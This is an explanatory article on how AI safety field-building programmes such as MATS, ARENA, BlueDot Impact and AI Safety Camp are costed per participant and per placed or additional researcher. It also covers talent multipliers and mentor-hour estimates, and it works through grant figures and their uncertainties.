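# Cost per placed researcher and talent multiplier estimates in AI safety field-building

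## What the two kinds of figure measure

AI safety is research and policy work to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. Doing that work oneself is called direct work, while recruiting, training and connecting people to do it is called field-building. In *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026), the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours estimates that the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025, and credits much of that growth to deliberate recruiting and training.

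Field-builders and their funders use two kinds of figure to argue that field-building is worthwhile. The first is the number of dollars, or hours of experienced researchers' time, needed to bring one more person into the field. The second, the talent multiplier, is the direct work a field-builder causes others to do divided by the direct work the field-builder gives up. Both depend on a count of people, and most of their problems start with who is counted.

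### The programmes

BlueDot Impact teaches free online introductory courses to small cohorts. It grew out of reading groups at Cambridge in 2021 and had trained more than 10,000 people by late 2026, according to its *About us* page. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a machine-learning engineering bootcamp. For its ninth run, in October 2026, it planned to bring about 30 people to London for four to five weeks, mostly of pair-programming exercises, with a one-week research project at the end.

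AI Safety Camp is a part-time online project camp that lasts three months. People with a research idea and some research experience apply to lead a project, then pick a team from those who apply to join it. The camp asks each lead for at least ten hours a week. MATS is a mentored fellowship, the most selective of the four. Its fellows do research full time for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London under an established researcher, and they can apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funding. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 people have taken part since late 2021.

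The formats call for very different spending. An online course has no housing costs. ARENA pays for travel, accommodation and meals but gives no stipend. MATS pays for its fellows' housing and computing time and gives them a stipend. AI Safety Camp had no money for stipends when it called for project leads for its 2026 edition.

Many people go through more than one of these programmes. The *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* arranges them in levels, from short bootcamps up through part-time online fellowships to full-time fellowships. It estimates that MATS accepted about 5% of applicants for summer 2026, and that SPAR, a part-time online mentorship programme, accepted roughly 20% in autumn 2025. ARENA lists MATS scholars among its alumni. Two or three programmes can therefore each report the same researcher as a success.

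Field-building also covers university groups, conferences, shared offices, career advice, and books and videos that reach people who never sign up for anything. Cost per person is easiest to work out for programmes with an enrolment list, so the published estimates tend to cover courses, camps and fellowships.

### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gives far more to AI safety field-building than other donors do. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its team for this work, which it calls "capacity-building", gave away over $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) by Asya Bergal, who works on the team. The team had 11 staff, a third of the organisation's AI grantmakers. MATS and BlueDot Impact are among its biggest grantees.

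Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million for technical AI safety research in the same year. The funder, the largest in the field, was spending about as much on finding and training people as on technical research grants, although the comparison is slightly inexact because its capacity-building team also covers other catastrophic risks.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), whose numbers are mostly best guesses from public information, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety donations in 2025 at $400 million. The next largest funders were Longview Philanthropy at $60 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away Jaan Tallinn's money, at $35 million. The bulletin warns that some dollars are counted twice, because Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, which began making its own grants in 2026.

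### One programme, three costs

If a programme spends $500,000 in a year and takes 20 participants, its cost per participant is $25,000, whatever the participants do afterwards.

A year later, 10 of the 20 work in AI safety research. These 10 are the programme's placed researchers, and the cost per placed researcher is $50,000. The count includes everyone who ended up in the field, even people who already had a job offer before the programme began.

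The last step is to ask what the ten would have done without the programme, which evaluators call the counterfactual. Suppose six would have become safety researchers anyway, through another fellowship or a direct application. The other four would not have, so they count as additional researchers, and the cost per additional researcher is $125,000.

The same steps work for time. Mentor hours are the hours that experienced researchers spend selecting and supervising participants. At 18 hours per participant, the programme uses 360 mentor hours, or nine 40-hour weeks not spent on research.

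| | People | Dollars for each | Mentor hours for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 | $25,000 | 18 |
| Placed researchers | 10 | $50,000 | 36 |
| Additional researchers | 4 | $125,000 | 90 |

All three dollar figures are correct. Half the participants find research jobs, and 40% of those placed are additional, so one participant in five is an additional researcher and the cost per additional researcher is five times the cost per participant. One programme's cost per placed researcher is not comparable with another's cost per additional researcher, because the first counts everyone who finds a research job and the second counts only those who are additional.

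Figures further down the table rest on weaker evidence. Spending and enrolment come directly from the accounts. Counting placements requires a follow-up survey and a decision about which jobs to include, and programmes decide this differently. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni now work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". In a funding appeal, AI Safety Camp counted 43 jobs that alumni took "in AI Safety", which may not all be research jobs. Neither figure measures how many people became researchers because of the programme.

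Evaluators cannot directly observe how many additional researchers a programme produced, because they cannot see what would have happened without it. They have to ask participants what they would otherwise have done, or find a comparison group. If the invented programme produced two additional researchers instead of four, its cost per additional researcher would double to $250,000, while its cost per placed researcher would stay at $50,000.

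A strict count of additional researchers also omits acceleration, where a programme brings forward work that would have come later. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that he would probably have found his way into the field regardless, but that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner. He would count as zero additional people, even though the grant and fellowship brought his work forward.

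### Average and marginal cost

The $25,000 per participant is an average cost, total spending divided by the number of participants. A donor considering another gift needs to know the marginal cost, the extra spending that one more participant requires. Suppose $300,000 of the invented budget goes on staff, teaching material and an office, which the programme needs whether it takes 15 people or 25, and the other $200,000 goes on travel, housing and stipends at $10,000 per participant. The 21st participant then costs $10,000.

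If the 21st participant has the same one-in-five chance of becoming an additional researcher, the marginal cost per additional researcher is $50,000, well under the average of $125,000. But the programme ranked that person below the other 20, and if the chance is one in ten, the figure rises to $100,000. Unlike cost, mentor time per participant does not fall with scale, since the 21st participant needs about 18 hours like everyone else. If no mentor has those hours to spare, more money will not create the extra place.

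A low average cost is little evidence that a programme can use another grant. In March 2022 Claire Zabel, who then led the equivalent team at Open Philanthropy, judged one-to-one advice from 80,000 Hours more cost-effective on average than scholarships at getting people to change careers. But the advice service could not absorb much more money, so the scholarships were still a good use of the next dollar.

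The same comparison shows why it helps to count dollars and hours separately. A career change through advice took a moderate amount of money and a lot of advisers' time, while one through a scholarship took a lot of money, some of the funder's time and none of the advisers'. Zabel thought the time of committed, skilled people was scarcer than money, and her team had begun to think more about output per hour than output per dollar. She wrote that the team would ideally have had an exchange rate between hours and dollars that it trusted. Without one, it had no agreed way to combine the two measures when a programme looked good on one and poor on the other.

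### The talent multiplier

Bergal introduces the talent multiplier, which does not involve money, with the example of a person who can either do a little direct work or spend the same time persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for life. Persuading the friend nearly doubles the person's lifetime contribution, provided that the friend is in fact as talented and the persuasion works.

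Suppose two people who would otherwise have been researchers spend one year as staff of the invented programme, and each of the four additional researchers does two years of research as a result. The programme then gains eight years of research and gives up two, so its multiplier is 4. Including the mentors' nine weeks in the time given up lowers the multiplier to about 3.7. Counting all ten placed researchers, instead of the four additional ones, raises it from 4 to 10, so the choice of whom to count affects the multiplier just as it affects the cost.

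In other respects the two figures can change independently. If the programme doubles its stipends, the cost per additional researcher goes up and the multiplier stays the same. If it replaces its two staff with capable organisers who would never have done research, the cost may not change, but the multiplier rises sharply because hardly any direct work is lost. A programme can therefore be expensive despite a high multiplier, or cheap but a poor use of a gifted researcher's year.

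### Who uses the figures

Funders want to know where the next grant does most good. Coefficient Giving describes its traditional approach as equalising marginal returns, which means moving money between areas until an extra dollar does roughly the same good in each. In the discussion under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a Coefficient Giving grantmaker explained that organisations the funder rates highly sometimes have unfilled budgets because their extra spending would do some good, but less than the funder's bar requires "on the current margin". The marginal cost per additional researcher is the right figure for deciding where the next grant should go, but it is also the hardest to estimate. To make better-informed grants, Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people in late 2020, most of them involved or interested in work on the long-term future, about what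 had brought them in and helped them.

Money may no longer be the tightest constraint. According to that post, Coefficient Giving's main donor is expected to fund about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026, but there are too few people to investigate where the money should go. When experienced people are scarcer than money, cost in hours deserves more weight than it usually gets.

Programmes use the figures to raise money. In early 2024, when AI Safety Camp was close to shutting down, it told potential donors that an evaluation it had commissioned from the consultancy Arb Research had produced a preliminary cost per new researcher. One critic replied that a few people produce most of the value of research, so a count of new researchers is a poor measure of what a programme has achieved. A former participant who had donated agreed that the metric was "not great" but pointed to how many colleagues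 had started out at the camp. In a later appeal, for its 12th edition, AI Safety Camp cited alumni who had found jobs and founded organisations, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match donations made by the end of March 2026. A programme seeking donations has good reason to emphasise placed researchers, who are easier to document than additional ones and always at least as numerous.

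The multiplier is aimed mostly at individuals choosing a career. Bergal argues that many people about to take research or policy jobs at places such as Apollo Research, METR and RAND would do more good by founding a field-building organisation or joining one early. She concedes that she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work and is offering her intuitions. 80,000 Hours gives similar advice to a wider readership, but adds that a field-builder who helps ten people into good jobs is responsible for "a fraction of their impact", and that whether those fractions add up to more than the value of the field-builder's own research depends on what the ten would have done without the help.

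## Dollars spent per participant

Cost per participant should be the easiest of these figures to calculate, but programmes often omit staff pay from their published costs, and funders sometimes pay for one cohort through grants to two or three organisations. For MATS and ARENA, the grants and accounts narrow the cost to a range.

### What a place includes

A residential programme pays for stipends, housing, meals, travel, computing time, desks, staff and selecting applicants. Programmes advertise the first few to attract applicants. For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 budget for the computing time needed to run experiments on AI models, housing, meals, travel and a research manager.

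For autumn 2026, MATS shortened the fellowship to 10 weeks and quoted monthly rates of $5,000 for the stipend and $8,000 for compute. That comes to roughly $11,500 in stipend and $18,500 in compute, so a place can cost about $30,000 before housing, travel and staff. Fellows don't have to use the whole compute budget, and those working on governance probably use little of it.

LASR Labs, which runs 13-week research projects in London, gave participants £11,000 for its summer 2026 round, plus food, office space and travel. Participants paid their rent from the stipend, unlike at MATS. TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, provides neither stipends nor housing. It teaches part of ARENA's curriculum on 14 Saturdays, and participants in its first round, in Sydney and Melbourne in 2025, kept their jobs or studies and lived at home.

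### MATS

In a 2023 appeal on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects directly, MATS estimated its own cost per scholar at about $35,000, "not including staff time spent on program elements". At the time, MATS had eight full-time staff, and its latest cohort had 60 scholars and 15 mentors.

MATS spent $2,926,442 in 2024, including $1,284,514 on pay and benefits, according to its tax filing on Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofits' accounts. If MATS took 120 scholars that year, two cohorts of the size given in the appeal, staff cost about $10,700 per scholar. Adding that to the $35,000 gives about $46,000 per scholar.

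The filing does not cover the whole cost, though. Non-staff spending came to $1.6 million, or about $13,700 for each of 120 scholars, far less than $35,000. Some of the rest probably went through other organisations. According to MATS's *Financial Transparency*, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) was its fiscal sponsor (a charity that receives and manages money for a project) until 2024. Another nonprofit, AI Safety Support, also received grants for MATS.

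Open Philanthropy's grants for programmes 6.0 and 7.0, the summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 cohorts, show how much this matters. The funder recommended $3,382,029 to MATS itself (Open Philanthropy, *MATS Research*, 2024) and $2,381,609 to AI Safety Support for the same two programmes (Open Philanthropy, *AI Safety Support*, 2024). Two further grants, totalling $2,321,550, went to MATS for the winter cohort's research projects. Because MATS was growing, the table divides the money by cohorts of 60, the size in the appeal, and by illustrative cohorts of 90.

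| Grants counted | Total | Per scholar, cohorts of 60 | Per scholar, cohorts of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To MATS for both programmes | $3,382,029 | $28,200 | $18,800 |
| Adding AI Safety Support's | $5,763,638 | $48,000 | $32,000 |
| Adding winter research projects | $8,085,188 | $67,400 | $44,900 |

Counting only the first grant would give a cost of at most $28,200 per place, which is less than MATS's own figure even though that figure excludes staff costs.

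In November 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,641,368 to BERI for MATS, according to Good Ventures' grant record *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2023). That month it also recommended $732,631 to AI Safety Support for the winter 2023–24 cohort. If both grants paid for that cohort and it had about 60 scholars, the cost was about $56,000 per scholar.

These estimates are imprecise because other donors also contributed, and some of the money may have paid for scholars who stayed on after the main programme. Still, $35,000 looks like a lower bound, and $50,000 is a safer guess for those years.

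MATS expects about 75% of fellows to continue past the 12-week fellowship into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which may cost more than the fellowship itself. In October 2024 Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety Support $709,567 so that up to 10 MATS mentors and scholars could continue their research, according to Longterm Wiki, which copies funders' grant records. If that grant's minimum of about $71,000 per person were typical and 75% of fellows continued, extensions would add about $53,000 for every person who starts. This estimate is weak because it uses one grant that also covers mentors, but a cost per participant that covers only the first 12 weeks omits a large part of what funders pay.

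MATS's income has since grown quickly. Cash donations on MATS's own list total about $6.2 million for 2024 and $20.9 million for 2025. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures gave 96% of the 2025 money. Dividing $20.9 million by the number of fellows in 2025 would overstate the cost of a place, because gifts received in one year can pay for later cohorts, and MATS moved to three fellowships a year in 2026. Technology companies also give credits and subscriptions, such as $100,000 from Google in November 2025 and $120,000 from OpenAI in March 2026. These save MATS some cash but are small compared with compute budgets of $12,000 or more per fellow.

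### ARENA

ARENA's grants are easier to match to participants. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £245,895, or about $318,000 (*Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator AI Safety Technical Program*, 2024). ARENA 4.0 had 33 participants in September 2024. If the grant covered only that round, it came to about £7,450 ($9,600) per participant. A reader commenting on ARENA's report asked whether the grant amount was what the round had cost, but got no reply.

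The dates suggest that Open Philanthropy's July 2024 grant paid for ARENA 4.0. The grant came after ARENA 3.0 had finished, and ARENA 5.0 did not begin until late April 2025. By then ARENA was in what its staff call the "2025 grant period", for which the funder recommended £817,200 (about $1 million), according to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator AI Safety Technical Program* (2025).

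Rounds 5.0, 6.0 and 7.0 had 28, 27 and 29 participants. The larger grant comes to about £9,700 for each of those 84 people, 30% more than in 2024. Housing may explain part of the rise. ARENA increased its accommodation budget for 5.0, and for 7.0 it moved everyone into one apartment block near the office, which cost slightly more than the scattered Airbnb flats it had used before. But if the grant also paid for ARENA 8.0, which started with 27 people in 2026, the figure falls to about £7,400 each, no higher than in 2024.

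Another reader of the 4.0 report asked how much ARENA had spent in total, saying that nobody could compare it with other programmes without that figure. The reader also doubted that five weeks with all expenses paid was a cheap way for someone to find out that safety work did not suit them, when a weekend hackathon might do the same. ARENA's staff replied that the marginal cost per participant was relatively low, because they covered travel and accommodation but paid no stipend. That may well be true, but it does not answer the question about total spending.

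### Online courses

Programs that don't involve travel cost much less per participant. BlueDot Impact received $2,468,511 in general support for the two years from August 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact*. It has trained more than 10,000 people, but over several years. If 5,000 of them took a course during the two years of the grant, the grant comes to about $490 per person, and if 2,500 did, about $990. Both figures would be higher if BlueDot also spent other income on courses, and lower if it spent some of the grant on other things.

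A figure like this depends mostly on enrolment. TARA's organisers reported that BlueDot planned in 2025 to train 100,000 people over the following four and a half years, or about 22,000 a year. At that enrolment, the same annual grant would work out to about $55 per person. This is only an illustration, because BlueDot would almost certainly need more staff and money to teach so many people.

Longterm Wiki's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* lists a $13,300 grant from August 2024 for SPAR, which runs online mentorships. Such a small grant is unlikely to have been the whole budget, so it can't be used to estimate the cost per participant.

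### The cost of one more participant

TARA's first round cost A$18,880 for 21 participants, an average of A$899 each (roughly US$580), according to its report by Nelson Gardner-Challis and Ruben Castaing. They wrote that one more student would have cost A$382.

At A$382 each, the 21 participants account for about A$8,000 of the spending. The other A$10,900 is fixed. With 30 participants, the average would have dropped to about A$744 if one teaching assistant could support them all. When a class becomes too large for one assistant, the next participant adds A$382 plus a second assistant's pay, and the average jumps.

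MATS has also published marginal costs. Donations through Manifund paid for 8.5 extra scholars in winter 2023–24, at a cost MATS later calculated as $22,400 each, and MATS expected an extra place in summer 2024 to cost $24,400. Both figures are well below the $35,000 average and about half the $50,000 that seems more likely once staff are included. An extra scholar needs a stipend and housing, but MATS had presumably already paid for the office and events.

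The marginal figure suits someone giving $25,000, but not a funder deciding whether MATS should double in size, because staff costs stay fixed only for small changes in the number of scholars. MATS had eight full-time staff at the time of the Manifund appeal, and its 2024 tax filing lists 27 employees, though some may have been part-time or temporary. A funder who multiplied $24,400 by an extra 60 scholars would leave out most of the cost of the extra staff needed.

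### Costs outside the budget

Participants' forgone pay is usually the largest cost that programme budgets leave out. Ten of the 33 people at ARENA 4.0 had more than four years' experience as software engineers. An engineer on £80,000 a year who takes five weeks of unpaid leave gives up about £7,700, slightly more than the grant paid for the place.

Adding participants' lost pay to a program's spending can count stipends twice. An engineer on $150,000 who joins MATS for 12 weeks gives up about $34,600 in salary and receives a $15,000 stipend, for a net loss of $19,600. Only this net loss should be added to MATS's spending, which already includes the stipend. The total depends heavily on who takes part. A student on summer holiday may give up almost nothing, and TARA's participants, who study on Saturdays, give up free time instead of pay.

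A donor who cares only about AI safety might reasonably ignore an engineer's lost salary, but not the safety work that participants already in the field give up to attend. ARENA 5.0 took eight alignment researchers for four to five weeks each, taking up to 40 weeks from direct work, unless they were between jobs or would have spent the time studying anyway. ARENA reported that most participants with confirmed safety jobs or doctoral places at the end of that round already had them before it began, and came largely to do better in those roles.

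TARA's average of A$899 per participant also excludes donated space and labour. The company Bellroy in Melbourne and the Sydney Knowledge Hub provided rooms for free, and volunteers did much of the organising. TARA's organisers expect later rounds to cost more because some of those volunteers would become paid staff. If two people each worked one eight-hour day a week for the 14 weeks, paying them A$50 an hour would add A$11,200, or A$533 per participant, and raise the average to A$1,432. TARA also used ARENA's teaching material for free, so ARENA covered some of the cost of the course.

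ARENA and LASR Labs both run at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office that received $1,647,005 in general support from Open Philanthropy in 2025. If ARENA pays LISA less than its desks cost, the difference is part of ARENA's real cost but appears only in LISA's budget. To add up the cost of training in London, a funder would have to divide the LISA grant among the programmes and research organisations that work there.

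Rejected applicants also spend time. ARENA 7.0 selected 34 of about 370 applicants for its 30 places, and 29 took part. ARENA's programme lead, who posts as JamesH, roughly estimated that the initial application takes 60 to 90 minutes for someone who already follows the field, but conceded that this might be wrong. At that rate, the roughly 336 rejected applicants spent about 340 to 500 hours in total, or 12 to 17 hours per participant. Those who got further also spent time on the coding test and interviews. ARENA 8.0 drew 571 applications and made 30 offers, which raises the figure to between 20 and 30 hours per participant.

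MATS had 1,220 applicants for summer 2024 and expected to accept 3% to 5% of them. If it accepted 5% and each application took one to two hours, the time MATS quotes for its autumn 2026 application, rejected applicants spent a combined 19 to 38 hours per accepted scholar. The real total was probably higher, because mentors also set their own difficult selection questions.

Some of these hours are useful. Preparing an application can teach people something about the field, and four of ARENA 7.0's participants had impressed the staff in earlier rounds. Most applicants are also not yet safety researchers, so the field loses less from an hour of their time than from an hour of a mentor's. Light selection also has drawbacks. TARA chose its 21 participants from 46 applicants on written applications alone, and some participants found that skill gaps between programming partners held them back. Its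 organisers are considering coding tests and interviews for future rounds, which would take more staff and applicant time.

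## Mentor hours spent per participant

Supervising a new researcher well takes someone who has already led research projects. AI safety has few such people, and most of them are busy with their own research. People who run training programmes disagree about whether this shortage limits the field more than a lack of money does.

### Whether mentors are scarcer than money

Ryan Kidd, who has helped lead MATS since 2022 and is now its chief executive, argued in a comment on Holton and Yagudin's Arb Research evaluation of AI Safety Camp that training and mentorship, more than money, generally limit how many new safety researchers the field can produce. He wrote that producing a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship, because much of the knowledge is hard to write down. He would expect substantially less impact if all of MATS's money went instead to the Long-Term Future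 Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers. He also thought the number of people the field can employ depends largely on its supply of good research leads, who can choose and run useful projects.

An AI Safety Camp organiser agreed about the Long-Term Future Fund but was "not so sure" that mentorship was the tightest limit. The organiser was also unsure how MATS compared with funding researchers living in places cheaper than London or the San Francisco Bay Area. The organiser added that if Kidd was right, donors should give more to MATS, AI Safety Camp and similar programmes.

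MATS's experience in winter 2023–24 supports the organiser's doubt. According to its retrospective on that cohort, MATS had too little money to admit as many fellows as its mentors wanted, so most mentors got fewer than they had asked for. Money was the tighter limit that winter, although MATS named mentor time as the limit in its statement of strategy.

Evidence from late 2025 fits Kidd's claim better. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior people able to supervise others, even at organisations with money to hire. Many organisations therefore recruit only people who need little supervision. These are impressions rather than measurements, and MATS has an interest in the conclusion. Some large organisations had enough supervisors but could not get approval for more posts. Still, donations to MATS more than tripled between 2024 and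 2025, and a programme with more money is more likely to run short of mentors.

### Contact time at MATS

According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows should expect at least an hour of meetings with their mentor each week, plus messages in between. The time varies by stream, a group of fellows working under one or more mentors. MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists one biosecurity mentor who offers two half-hour meetings a week and will not debug code. At the Alignment Research Center, a theory group in Berkeley, the minimum is an hour a week, and two or three hours are not unusual.

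Turner and Cloud promise more mentor time than most in *Apply for Alignment Mentorship from TurnTrout and Alex Cloud*. Each meets every fellow for about 45 minutes a week, a combined 1.5 hours. Over 12 weeks, that comes to 18 hours per fellow, a reasonable central figure for MATS. The 10-week programme in autumn 2026 would reduce this to 15 hours.

Shared meetings reduce the mentor hours spent per participant. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*, Nanda offers each pair of fellows 1.5 hours a week, which comes to 18 hours per pair over 12 weeks, or nine per fellow. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes another stream that combines a weekly hour alone with each fellow and a two-hour weekly group meeting. With three fellows, the mentor spends five hours a week, or 1 hour 40 minutes per fellow, and each fellow gets three hours with the mentor.

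In winter 2023–24 the median fellow reported two hours a week of communication with a mentor, and the average was three. Surveys of fellows can overstate the time mentors spend, because adding up the answers counts a group meeting once for each fellow who attended. They also leave out the time a mentor spends alone reading drafts, which fellows do not see.

At 18 mentor hours each, the 120 fellows of summer 2026 would need 2,160 hours, slightly more than one person's working year. That is about 22 hours for each of the cohort's 100 mentors, or less than two hours a week. This is little time for the field as a whole, so if mentors are scarce, the likely reason is that few people have the judgement the job requires. Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how AI models work internally, calls this judgement research taste. It takes very little time to use but years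 to learn, because feedback on research decisions is poor.

### Selection and extensions

Mentors also spend time choosing their fellows. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, according to MATS's analysis of its selection process. Language models screened out clearly weak applicants and graded the rest. About 600 applicants reached the mentors, who made about 120 offers. If each of the 600 applied to three streams and mentors spent 15 minutes on each application, reading took 450 hours, or nearly four hours per offer. Interviews and work tests, which MATS says mentors often add, would increase that figure.

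Nanda's process takes more work. For the cohort that began in January 2026, he planned to take about 32 people into a five-week online phase for about eight places, or about four trainees for every fellow he would supervise. Not all of this work counts as selection, because some of the people he doesn't choose also benefit. In an earlier round, he helped eight to ten of them write papers, and five others found a different MATS mentor.

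The funded extension adds mentor time after the first 12 weeks. It accounts for about 60% of all the time fellows spend at MATS, according to MATS (2026). Mentors meet extension fellows less often and expect them to work very independently. If they met each fellow for half an hour a week over six months, that would take 13 hours. About 75% of fellows continue, so the extension would add roughly 10 hours per starting fellow. With four hours for selection, the total would be about 32 hours per fellow instead of 18. Year-long extensions would raise it to about 42.

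### Other programmes

SPAR mentors can commit 2 to 10 hours a week for three months, or 26 to 130 hours per project. When Kairos took over the programme, its *Apply to be a mentor in SPAR* gave a range of 2 to 12 hours a week, depending on how many people a mentor accepted and how closely the mentor wanted to supervise them. SPAR participants work only 5 to 20 hours a week, so an hour of mentoring there supports less research than at MATS.

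At LASR Labs, three or four participants write a paper together under one supervisor, with help from the programme's staff. If the supervisor spent 1.5 hours a week with the team for the 12 weeks of writing, that would be 4.5 to 6 supervisor hours per participant.

AI Safety Camp's project leads give much more time. At the camp's minimum of 10 hours a week, a lead spends about 130 hours over three months. Teams normally have three to five people including the lead, so the lead spends 33 to 65 hours per other member.

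| Programme | Mentor's or lead's hours a week | Participants sharing them | Hours per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, Turner and Cloud | 1.5 between them | 1 | 18 |
| MATS, Nanda | 1.5 | 2 | 9 |
| SPAR | 2–10 | 4 (assumed) | 7–33 |
| LASR Labs | 1.5 (assumed) | 3–4 | 5–6 |
| AI Safety Camp | at least 10 | 2–4 | at least 33–65 |

The AI Safety Camp row is not directly comparable with the others because its leads are working members of their teams and spend much of their time on research they wanted to do anyway.

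### What the hours are worth

Holton and Yagudin put base pay for technical staff at private organisations at $200,000 to $300,000 a year, and total pay at OpenAI or Anthropic at up to $1 million with equity. At 2,000 hours a year, $300,000 works out to $150 an hour and $1 million to $500 an hour.

Answers to MATS's winter 2023–24 survey imply a higher price, with the average mentor valuing an hour at $690. The survey asked mentors how large a grant they would accept in place of the help they got from MATS's research managers, and how many productive hours that help had gained them. The estimate is probably too high, because research managers also helped mentors in ways besides saving them time. It is also based on about 15 mentors at most.

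The table prices the 18 contact hours at $150 and $690. Dividing by 75%, the share of MATS alumni now working in the field, gives the figure per placed researcher, although some of those alumni may not do research. Holton and Yagudin could not find an estimate of the additional share for MATS, so the last two rows use the invented programme's 20% and 10%, the top of their range for AI Safety Camp.

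| | Mentor hours | At $150 an hour | At $690 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per fellow | 18 | $2,700 | $12,400 |
| Per placed researcher | 24 | $3,600 | $16,600 |
| Per additional researcher, if 20% are additional | 90 | $13,500 | $62,100 |
| Per additional researcher, if 10% are additional | 180 | $27,000 | $124,200 |

Mentor time is a modest addition to the roughly $50,000 that a MATS place cost in those years, about 5% at the lower hourly price and 25% at the higher. Supervision would cost as much as everything else only if a mentor's hour were worth nearly $2,800, four times what mentors' own answers implied. Anyone who thinks mentors are the tightest limit therefore has to believe that a good research lead's time is worth far more to the field than the lead earns, or that higher pay would not produce many more leads. Both are plausible, but salaries don't provide evidence for either.

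### What mentors get back

These hours are gross figures. Of the mentors MATS surveyed in winter 2023–24, 95% said that mentoring one more fellow would have taken time from their own projects. But fellows often work on their mentor's research agenda, and over 12 weeks a full-time fellow works 480 hours to the mentor's 18. If an hour of the fellow's work advances that agenda at least 4% as much as an hour of the mentor's, the agenda progresses no more slowly than it would have without the fellow. Some mentors also said they would otherwise have spent the winter mentoring for another programme, so MATS took little or no research time from them.

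In the same survey, far fewer mentors than expected said that MATS had advanced their own agenda. MATS attributed this to first-time mentors expecting more than 10 weeks could deliver. Results also differ widely between mentors. Nanda reports that all his recent fellows have published their work as joint first authors at a leading machine-learning conference.

Mentoring also trains the mentor. Mentors in the survey estimated, on average, that they had become 18% better at mentoring than they would have been without MATS. One thought this experience mattered more than the research the fellows produced, and estimated that it let them supervise a given number of people three to six months sooner. These are the mentors' own estimates, but they fit the careers of some alumni. Alex Cloud went from MATS fellow to co-mentor alongside Alex Turner within one round. A former fellow who later supervises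 two people for 18 hours each provides twice the contact time they received from their own mentor.

### Research managers

MATS also pays staff to take over part of the supervision. Research managers meet most fellows and mentors every week, track projects, and help with obstacles and grant applications. MATS tried out the role in autumn 2023 with the mentor Ethan Perez. A staff member held a weekly check-in with each of his fellows and sent him a report. Perez said the reports gave him almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins.

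The savings were smaller for most mentors in the following cohort. The median mentor gained four productive hours over the 10 weeks, about 7% of the time a mentor would spend supervising three fellows for two hours a week each. The median fellow gained 10 hours. Of the mentors, 57% said they would probably not have spent the extra time with their fellows without research managers. Research managers in that cohort therefore mostly gave fellows support they would otherwise have gone without, and saved mentors only a little time.

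Research managers cost much less than mentors. A 2026 job notice, *AI Research Managers, Technical, Governance, or Technical AI Governance*, offered £62,000 to £75,000 a year pro rata to oversee five to eight projects at a fellowship in Cambridge. That is roughly $40 to $48 an hour, less than a third of the $150 rate for a senior researcher.

But research managers cannot do all of a mentor's job. Nanda describes his main contribution as choosing good problems, seeing when to abandon a dead end and designing experiments that settle a question. Among mentors who had worked with a research manager, 40% thought the manager could use more research experience. Some mentors delegate to their own junior colleagues instead. One biosecurity mentor in autumn 2026 meets fellows for 30 to 60 minutes a week and expects a postdoctoral researcher or doctoral student in the same group to give the fellows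 feedback about as often.

### Senior mentors or junior leads

AI Safety Camp saves senior researchers' time in a different way, by accepting less experienced research leads, so it can have many more of them. Its organiser, replying to Kidd, said MATS has very few, well-known mentors and has to organise around their limited time. People qualify as research leads at the camp after a year of a PhD or after finishing a programme such as MATS or an earlier camp. The number of participants, excluding leads, rose from 32 in the fourth camp to 130 in the ninth.

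The camp trains some of its own leads, so it can grow without taking many hours from the field's most experienced people. Its supervision is also cheap at market prices. At the $60,000 a year that Holton and Yagudin give for a junior independent researcher, the 33 to 65 hours a lead spends per participant are worth about $1,000 to $2,000, which is less than the value of 18 hours of a senior mentor's time.

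The drawback is lower-quality direction. The organiser acknowledged that some leads learn on the job alongside their teams and that this can create problems. To limit these problems, AI Safety Camp comments on project plans before accepting them and guarantees every prospective lead who applies on time at least one call. A participant may still spend months on a question that a more experienced supervisor would have dropped in the first week.

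MATS accepts the opposite risk. According to the winter 2023–24 retrospective, it would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one, because a poor match wastes a mentor's time. As a result, many capable people get no supervision from MATS. The contrast has narrowed since the organiser described it. In winter 2023–24, 20 mentors supervised 63 fellows, while the summer 2026 cohort had 100 mentors for 120 fellows.

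Alumni careers are a poor guide to which programme design provides better supervision, because the two programmes admit different people. A former participant recalled that the 2018 camp admitted about 80% of applicants, whereas MATS admits about 5%. MATS fellows would probably do better afterwards even if both programmes provided the same supervision.

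## From participants to additional researchers: the AI Safety Camp estimate

AI Safety Camp paid Arb Research $10,000 to estimate how many of its participants had become safety researchers because of the camp. Training programmes rarely publish such estimates. Holton and Yagudin published theirs in January 2024, with enough detail for readers to redo the arithmetic. They estimated that 5% to 10% of participants become additional researchers, at a cost to the camp of $12,000 to $30,000 each.

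### What the evaluators counted

Holton and Yagudin began with a simple model from growth economics, in which a field's output is the number of researchers multiplied by their effort, their productivity and how well the field matches them to projects. Only the number of researchers can grow without limit, because the other three factors have ceilings. A short camp was also unlikely to change anyone's working habits permanently. The evaluators therefore counted new researchers and left most other benefits out of the estimate.

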